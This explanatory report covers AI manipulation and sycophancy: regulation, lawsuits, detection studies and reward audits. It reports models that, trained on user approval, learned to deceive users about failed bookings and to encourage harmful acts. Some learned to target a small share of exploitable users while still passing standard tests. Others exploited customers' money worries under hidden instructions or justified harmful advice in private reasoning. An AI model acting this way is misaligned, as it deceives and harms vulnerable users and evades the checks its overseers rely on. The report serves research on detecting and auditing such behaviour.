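Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

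The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Office has found a violation.

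National authorities supervise many of the individual AI systems, and many are behind schedule. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027.

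### American laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower and more concrete. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not reach the warranty chatbot. Under the law, a company that runs a companion chatbot must:

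- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise,
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services, and
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

From July 2027, the company must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. A similar New York law, in effect since November 2025, requires disclosures and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

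These laws deal with real dangers, but a chatbot could obey both and still guilt-trip a lonely adult into staying online. An early draft of SB 243 came much closer to a rule on manipulation. It would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that provision. Reminders that a chatbot is software have limited value, since a teenager who knows this may still feel guilty about leaving it.

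At the federal level, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies that signed its September 2026 AI accord, including OpenAI and Google, have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadlines are not specific to manipulation. Whether the auditors examine it probably depends on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027.

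### What a court has decided

American courts have dealt with chatbot harm more than Congress has, but most of the claims before them are unproven. An important exception is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer and Google.

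In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the negligence claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. This matters for due care because a company that could defend everything its model writes as free speech would have less legal reason to test it.

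A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that the company had been careless. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury decided what tests a reasonable developer would have run.

### What the suits against OpenAI allege about testing

California's courts have grouped a series of private suits against OpenAI under a single judge. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, brought the first of the wrongful-death cases that August. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for its model GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Raine misused ChatGPT and that it urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

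Allan Brooks, who survived, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him over weeks of conversation that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" and says OpenAI knew its design would cause some users depression and psychosis. If his lawyers could prove that, the case would be one of recklessness and not only negligence.

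On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its allegations about testing are unusually detailed. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before that release. The state alleges that a one-week evaluation replaced months of testing, and that chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

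Based on these facts, Florida claims that OpenAI was negligent, and grossly negligent, because it failed to test ChatGPT adequately. It also claims that releasing a dangerous product without adequate testing is an unfair trade practice, and that OpenAI deceived consumers by telling them its testing was adequate. The deception claim depends only on whether OpenAI's description of its testing was true, not on how much testing due care requires.

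The trade-practices claims fall under a Florida statute that sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation. A company acts willfully if it "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and "should have known" is close to a negligence standard. An unfair practice must also cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. People often cannot avoid manipulation they don't notice, so the avoidance requirement may be easier to meet here than with most products.

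Even if the story about the launch is true, the argument has a gap. According to Florida, the team that complained of being rushed was the one that evaluates catastrophic risks. With more time, that team might have learned more about weapons or cyberattacks and nothing about flattery. The state would still need to show that a careful company would have run a different test, and that the test would have found the fault. Florida has some evidence that there was a fault to find. It cites an analysis of Brooks's conversations by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. But those conversations took place after the launch, and one man's conversations are not enough to show how common the behaviour was.

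Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy to manipulate users into longer conversations. OpenAI has described the flattery in its 2025 update as an unintended result of training. The negligence claim can succeed whether or not OpenAI intended the sycophancy.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they rely on consumer-protection law. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI responded that it had already built in protections for children and would keep improving them.

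Levy and *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) both describe suits about design and disclosure, in which the states say that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable and misled consumers about known risks. Neither describes a specific allegation about how OpenAI tested the model. Xinhua adds that some of the states want to restrict self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, though for a danger other than manipulation.

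OpenAI now faces about 80 suits from states and injured people, by the unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). In December 2025, a coalition of attorneys general that included the Pennsylvania Attorney General wrote to 13 AI companies to ask for robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. The letter does not have the force of law, but its recipients will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the danger. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and how it handles sycophancy, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

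*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a post on the lawyer's blog theinnovationattorney, suggests the investigation could lead to the theory that a company may have treated users unfairly if it trained a model to win approval at the expense of accuracy, knew about the conflict and did not test for it properly. The theory would cover every user who received a flattering answer on something important, so a state could act before a suicide occurred. The state would still have to show substantial injury, which is difficult when most of those users came to no visible harm.

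### What two companies require of themselves

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds at which a model's abilities call for extra precautions, and in September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and harm "at severe scale" could reasonably result. The company must then review whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model.

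OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* when it revised the document in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had rated how persuasive each major model was. GPT-4o's written arguments scored just inside "medium", which did not prevent its release. OpenAI explained that the framework covered severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

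OpenAI had some reason to drop the category, because it had not blocked a release and a framework for catastrophes may work better if it is short. The category would probably not have caught sycophancy either, since it measured whether a model could change people's political opinions. But ten days after dropping it, OpenAI released the update that it soon withdrew for flattering users, so the other safeguards it was relying on were not yet good enough.

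OpenAI has since added more relevant commitments. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, also bars them from using psychological manipulation to steer users towards an agenda of their own. These commitments fit the case of the man in the manic episode better than DeepMind's threshold does, because they don't depend on thousands of victims or on someone misusing the model. However, OpenAI wrote them itself and can change them.

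### Where the standards agree and where they are silent

Under both the European rules and the American negligence claims, a company can be responsible for manipulation it did not intend. Under the Code, developers should test for serious dangers before release, and the attorneys general and both companies accept this too. Nearly all of these standards address serious harm, so they do not cover a guilt trip that the customer sees through.

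None of the rules sets an acceptable rate of manipulative replies, or a minimum number or length of test conversations. They also do not specifically require developers to check whether their reward signals favour flattery or pressure, although the warranty chatbot's fault began in its reward signals.

An adult who is neither suicidal nor part of a targeted population therefore depends mostly on negligence and consumer-protection law. A court applying either would have to decide what the developer could have found by looking, which is often hard to determine in cases of manipulation.

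## Why manipulation is hard to detect in a model's outputs

A tester who reads a chatbot's reply can usually tell whether it contains an insult or instructions for making a weapon. Manipulation is harder to recognise because it often depends on something outside the reply. The reply itself may be polite, helpful in tone and even true.

### The same words can inform one person and manipulate another

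Suppose an appliance shop's chatbot tells a customer, "Money is tight for you, so a $60 warranty makes more sense than risking a $400 repair." If the appliance often breaks down and the customer has no other coverage, this is honest advice. But suppose the chatbot says the same thing to a customer who has mentioned that their credit card already insures new appliances for five years. The warranty is almost worthless to this customer, and the chatbot is using their worry about money to sell it. Someone who reads only the chatbot's sentence cannot tell whether it was honest advice or manipulation, because that depends on the customer's situation.

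*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much instructions hidden from the customer matter. In the study, 15 language models advised customers of invented companies under hidden instructions to promote an option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, a customer short of money asked an airline's assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the hidden instruction, but with it, the model mentioned how tight money was and recommended the voucher.

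The researchers then took replies that pushed the hidden option and swapped one sentence in the customer's message for its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." For 4,226 replies, this changed whether two other language models classed the reply as exploiting the customer's situation. A program given only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, because the reply was the same in both versions. A program also given the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time. Context mattered less over the whole test, where including the message raised the best program's accuracy only from 79% to 83%, so many exploitative replies do contain clues of their own.

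It is hard to tell from a reply why a model wrote it. When models were told to hide their aim, two human readers tried to identify which of 50 replies came from a model with a sales goal. They were right 56% and 66% of the time, not much better than guessing.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A chatbot may treat almost everyone well and manipulate only the people on whom manipulation works. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of how training can cause this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and trained it to earn a thumbs-up from users. No real people took part, because other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers tried this in four settings:

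- Therapy-style talk: the user wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and likes replies that support it. The chatbot learned to encourage drug abuse, theft and violence.
- Booking: the user asks for a flight, say, but the booking software fails where the user cannot see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Advice about a harmful action: the user is unsure whether to try something such as smoking, and gives better ratings after trying it. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.
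- Political questions: the user likes agreement. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training when every simulated user rewarded it. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded it, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else.

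Suppose that, out of 100 users, two exploitable ones approve of encouragement and the other 98 approve of sound advice. A chatbot that treats everyone the same pleases at most 98 of them, but one that can tell the two groups apart can please all 100, so training for approval favours telling them apart. Here the chatbot could use the users' background descriptions, which hinted that the exploitable ones were gullible or dependent on it. It also targeted these users when the descriptions did not say they were gullible.

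Williams and colleagues then ran standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the trained models. The scores often barely moved, even for models that had learned only from exploitable users. When only 2% of users had been exploitable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. A standard test may include no exploitable users, however many questions it asks, whereas a random sample of 100 conversations with this chatbot's users would have about an 87% chance of including at least one.

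The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. They first added ordinary safety examples to the training data, in some runs until these made up three quarters of it. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot trained on the filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, which is harder to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn the behaviour from borderline conversations the judge let through.

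In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture of behaviour in 13 widely used models. Their LLM judge detected no flat denials of fact in 13,000 simulated dialogues, but it detected sycophancy often and obfuscation fairly often. They suspect that ordinary safety training penalises blatant tactics and leaves subtler ones in place.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues has limits. Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Simulated users may not reward what real people reward, and the researchers concede that their scenario about harmful actions is unrealistic. Repeating the study with real people would be expensive, and hard to justify where the chatbot encourages drug abuse.

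The nearest parallel with real user feedback is much milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly on users' "Love" reactions. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions began to overuse "bye, sending love!", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. This confirms that a model can learn to seek real users' approval, but not that it will single out vulnerable users.

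Jiang and colleagues offer newer evidence of targeting, although their models were following a company's instructions and had not learned the behaviour from ratings. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money worries to promote the hidden option. Among the nine open models, the rate of exploitative replies was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers mentioned money trouble than when they said money was no problem. The behaviour is avoidable, since OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

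### Influence that builds up over weeks

Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening, and each time it tells him that he can always bring his troubles to it. After two months he has stopped phoning his daughter. A tester could read all sixty conversations without finding an objectionable reply, because each reassurance is kind on its own and the harm comes from the repetition.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that long dialogues and a chatbot's memory of earlier ones let small nudges accumulate. This is plausible, but most experiments are too short to test it. Jiang and colleagues examined single replies, and the dialogues in CogManip lasted four turns. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training became unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

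### Manipulation that looks like argument

The largest experiment on AI persuasion suggests that a long list of facts may work better than flattery or emotional pressure, which are what people tend to picture as manipulation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to persuade them of a particular view. Participants rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

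When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any of the psychological strategies tested. Some strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

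Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is consistent with this, since AI lost its advantage over skilled human persuaders when the researchers limited how much it could write.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

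The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They think the inaccuracy is probably a by-product of making so many claims. Training for persuasion alone could therefore make a model less truthful even if false claims did not make it more persuasive.

When a model persuades someone with many factual claims, whether that is manipulation depends partly on whether the claims are true. Using accurate, relevant facts is rational persuasion, even when it works very well. But a person who hears 25 claims in nine minutes can hardly examine them all, and if a third are false, much of the apparent evidence is misinformation. An accurate conversation and a partly false one can have the same calm tone and apparent respect for evidence, so a test for appeals to guilt or fear would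 pass both.

Testers can check false claims against outside sources, but selective claims are harder to catch because each one may be true. A shop's chatbot could list six real faults that washing machines develop and never mention that the machine being sold rarely has any of them. To notice the omission, a tester would have to know what an honest adviser would have included.

### How well people recognise manipulation

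In experiments, most users do not notice manipulation, so a developer cannot rely on them to report it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% chose one, compared with 22.4% of those using a search engine that listed them near the top. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% noticed any bias.

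Flattery is especially easy to miss. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) let 150 people flag suspicious replies while using a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. Both tasks included scripted manipulative tactics, but 80% of participants flagged none of them. Participants flagged sycophantic replies 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendations 77% of the time. Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 young adults who compared manipulative replies with neutral ones. The interviewees readily noticed sexual role play and commercial bias, but often mistook flattery and long-windedness for ordinary helpfulness.

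High ratings from users are weak evidence that a chatbot is honest. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), between 76% and 87% of participants found manipulative chatbots helpful. When the subject was money, 13% to 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being prompted, but only 8% to 10% did when the subject was an emotional problem.

### How well trained readers and LLM judges do

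People who know what to look for do better, but how much better depends on the question. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, two readers reached 0.90 on whether a reply pushed a particular option and 0.69 on whether it exploited something the customer had disclosed. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two members of the research team labeled the tactics and hidden incentives in 100 replies and reached only 0.35 to 0.49.

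LLM judges also often have trouble detecting manipulation. The classifier that Smith and colleagues tried barely agreed with their readers (kappa 0.01 to 0.11). In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three LLM judges agreed fairly well on whether an AI agent was heading for its destination, but much less on whether others could manipulate it along the way. When Jiang and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether a sales push exploited the customer's situation, the best averaged about 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models they trained specifically for this task reached 79% to 83%.

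LLM judges do well when the question is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge and human readers decided whether replies broke particular written rules about undesirable behaviour. The judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (88.9%). A low score for one LLM judge therefore doesn't show that all of them are useless. But a developer that relies on one, as Google DeepMind did in its study of manipulation, has to check it against people on the question at hand. Narrow rules can also miss tactics that nobody thought to write down. Jiang and colleagues' programs did noticeably worse on a kind of vulnerability that had been absent from their training.

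Even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are manipulative, and a judge classifies 83% of each kind correctly. It catches 83 of the manipulative replies but also flags 1,683 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 21 is correct. People would have to read the flagged replies to find the real cases, and they would still miss the 17 that the judge did not flag.

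### What can be found by other means

Much of the difficulty comes from reading one reply by itself. A developer can also look at the customer's message, the instructions given to the model and many other conversations. It can send the model pairs of messages that differ in one sentence, as Jiang and colleagues did, and see whether the model sells harder to the anxious customer. Williams and colleagues found that LLM judges could recognise the blatant cases in their therapy and political settings when the judges examined the kinds of conversation used in training. They note that only those who trained the model can run this check, because outsiders do not have those conversations.

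Access to a model's plans can also reveal a hidden aim. After finding their classifier unreliable, Smith and colleagues had a manipulative chatbot write a plan before each reply, naming any tactic and hidden incentive behind the reply. They showed this information to some of their 488 participants. The beliefs of this group moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of participants who saw only the replies.

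That chatbot was instructed to manipulate and to state its tactics. A model that has learned to manipulate from user ratings may not disclose its tactics. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in private before answering, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer that took such reasoning at face value would be wrongly reassured.

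Finding manipulative language in a model's outputs doesn't show how much it affected anyone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to conversations with 1,035 people whose beliefs the researchers had measured before and after. Most of the scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved, and the best correlation was only 0.14. Developers therefore have to study people as well as text to learn what effects a model's outputs have.

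Even complete records and a well-run experiment leave some questions unsettled. Two careful readers may know every fact about a conversation and still disagree about whether an appeal to a parent's guilt weakened the parent's reasoning or drew attention to a real reason. An experiment also cannot show what a particular person would have done otherwise. Suppose 300 of 1,000 customers buy a warranty after reading a line about their newborn, and 200 of 1,000 similar customers buy one after a plain answer. The line produced about 100 extra sales, but nobody can tell which of the 300 buyers would have bought one anyway.

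## Reward audits: checking what a model is trained to maximise

In a reward audit, a developer inspects reward signals and their data to see whether they favour manipulative or flattering answers. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed a chatbot that had learned to manipulate 2% of its users. The ratings used to train it gave clearer evidence of the problem, because those users had given high marks to answers that encouraged harmful behaviour. A developer can look for such patterns in its ratings before training a model on them.

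### The steps of an audit

An auditor with full access to a company's training would:

1. List every reward signal and its weight, including rubrics for LLM judges and signals that apply only to one product or personality.
2. Compare the answers that raters preferred with the ones they rejected, and count how often the preferred answer flatters the user, presses them or leaves out something they needed to know.
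3. Give the reward models and LLM judges matched pairs, meaning two answers that differ only in the feature under suspicion, and see which scores higher.
4. Check the product metrics that managers use to choose between versions of the model, such as time spent, return visits and sales.
5. Combine the signals as training will combine them, and repeat the tests.

The list in step 1 is less trivial than it sounds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal that favoured such words. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the words out of its training data, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had already started training, and employees who tested it noticed the habit at once. Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count, but a company that finds a habit of guilt-tripping this late has a worse problem,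 because guilt-tripping can harm users and no list of words will find every case.

Step 4 matters even if the company never trains on time spent, because releasing whichever version keeps people talking longer also selects for time spent, only more slowly.

### One matched pair

Suppose the shop audits its warranty chatbot before training. A customer with a newborn asks about a $60 warranty. Both answers in the pair say that one machine in twenty needs a repair, at a typical cost of $400. They differ only in the last sentence:

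- Reason: "With a newborn you'll be washing more, so a breakdown would be more of a nuisance."
- Guilt: "With a newborn, a good parent wouldn't take chances on clean clothes."

Both sentences favour the warranty, but only the first gives the customer something to weigh. The shop plans to use three signals, and the scores here are invented:

| Signal | Weight | Reason | Guilt | Effect of guilt on the total |
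|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Approval | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.015 |
| Chance of a sale | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.020 |
| Total | | 0.700 | 0.705 | +0.005 |

An auditor who examined only the first two signals would find nothing wrong. Both answers get the same accuracy score because they state the same facts, and customers like the guilt trip slightly less. Adding the sales signal makes the guilt trip score higher overall, which is why step 5 is necessary.

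A gap of 0.005 looks too small to matter, but some training methods magnify small gaps. In a common one called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and software converts each reward into a relative score:

relative score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If half the answers in a group use the reason and half use guilt, the average is 0.7025 and the standard deviation is 0.0025. The guilt answers score +1 and the others −1, as they would if the gap were a hundred times larger. The gap has less effect when the answers also differ in other ways, but over thousands of prompts it still pushes the model towards using guilt.

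One pair proves little, so the auditor needs hundreds, covering many products and kinds of customer. A language model can write them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) told one to rewrite an answer twice, once to make it more agreeable by validating the user's perspective, without being "over the top", and once to remove all such language. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, makes it less likely that a difference in score comes from the rewriting itself. The auditor should also include pairs that differ in some harmless way, such as length, to learn how much scores vary when they shouldn't.

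### What such probes have found

Matched pairs have exposed faults in reward models that anyone can download. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested several of these models on questions containing a misconception. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the misconception scored higher on average than answers that corrected it.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers took questions for which a reward model had scored the right answer highest, then added a remark that the user thought a wrong answer was right. The reward models switched to the user's answer in 12% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. They then tried to erase the part of each model's internal activity that distinguished agreement from disagreement. This cut one model's switching rate from 54.5% to 30.2% on one set of questions, but raised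 another's from 75.6% to 88.7% on a set of maths problems.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias in a reward model redirects training towards others. It cites an experiment in which a model that learned to exploit a reward model's bias towards long answers also became more sycophantic. An auditor therefore has to repeat every probe after each correction, including those the reward model passed before.

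Good instructions do not guarantee a good reward signal. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had a language model choose between answers under the guidance of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, then fitted a reward model to those choices. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight. The researchers could see this because their reward model was a weighted sum of scores for named behaviours, and they could correct it by forbidding positive weights on undesirable behaviours. Most reward models produce only a single number, so an auditor has to infer the weights from matched pairs.

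### What people's preferences reward

The largest audit of preference data so far comes from Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. They had an LLM judge rate how far each answer agreed with the user, and also whether the user's claim deserved agreement. For each dataset they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. This gap was:

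- 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers picked the more helpful answer,
- 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public voted on answers from competing models, and
- 1.5 points in Community Alignment, where people in five countries chose among four answers.

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference for agreement was legitimate. When the user's factual claim was correct, the gap in favour of agreement was over 14 points in the first two datasets.

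The averages hide worse cases. When users made invalid claims about morality or about other people, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Someone who wants to hear that they were right to humiliate a colleague may therefore get a very different answer depending on which dataset was used to train the chatbot. An auditor who looked only at the 8.6-point average would have missed this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three groups of raters understood their task differently, so a developer can influence the result by changing whom it asks and how.

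Their figures depend on an LLM judge. When they repeated the analysis with two other judges, both still rated the preferred answers as more agreeable in every dataset, but the three judges often classified individual answers differently. One classed 42% of the answers as inappropriate agreement and another 31%. An audit is therefore better for comparing datasets than for measuring how much sycophancy each one contains.

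### What judges' rubrics reward

Companies increasingly replace human raters with LLM judges that follow a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, with no mention of sycophancy. The social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the supportiveness rubric penalised answers that "challenge the user's position".

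They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 of these kindly rubrics and on 20 opposite ones that put accuracy or candour first. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the kindly rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, against 36.93% for their opposites, a difference of 2.95 points. The rate for a model trained with a neutral judge was 37.89%, so the kindly rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by about two points. The effect is modest, but it was still growing when training stopped. The difference between the kindly and opposite rubrics had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500.

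The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy. Values chosen at random moved it in both directions, so the experiment shows that an auditor should read a judge's rubric, which takes an afternoon, but not how often ordinary rubrics go wrong. To pick the values, the researchers showed a language model 20 pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one appropriate, and asked which a judge devoted to a given value would choose. The model named the sycophantic answer 90% of the time for empathy and 55% for safety. A company could use the same kind of pairs to test its real judge.

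### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Two recent studies suggest that models acquire much of their sycophancy before they are trained on preference data, which has had most of the blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests, covering factual questions, opinions and personal advice, on three open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. By the end of fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score on every test was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose most in a still later stage, which used rewards that a program can verify and that don't depend on approval.

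Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity in each model that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly different training examples produced it. The four datasets that produced it most strongly in each model all came from fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

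This does not fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so some of the flattery may come indirectly from human preferences. The three models are also small.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 copies of 30 open models, saved at different points in training. They supplied the model's first verdict on a moral question, had a user disagree, and checked whether the model changed the verdict more often than after a neutral remark. Most models already gave way to disagreement before fine-tuning or preference training began. Later training sometimes increased and sometimes decreased how much models gave way on average, but it largely determined which questions they gave way on.

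One question concerned a person who baked peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When a user disagreed, the chance that the model Hermes-3 would abandon its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chat model, built from the same base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%. A company that builds on someone else's model therefore can't rely on an audit of a related product. For the largest model Huang and Cai tested this way, they could identify the most vulnerable questions with 90% precision from the model's previous stage, but with only 50% precision from a related model.

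Some sycophancy appears only after training, so inspecting the rewards would not reveal it. Many chatbots store a profile of the user and place it before each question. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph profile matching the supposed user, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were written to suit them, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

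A developer that audits only its preference data can find no problems and still release a sycophantic model. It also needs to examine its fine-tuning examples and rubrics, and to test the finished product with memory switched on.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) uses an economic model to suggest that a company can benefit from its chatbot's flattery even if no signal rewards the chatbot for it. Its example is a company that advertises its chatbot's brilliance at mathematics and wants users to think it equally reliable on other subjects, such as diets. The company gains nothing directly when the chatbot agrees with users.

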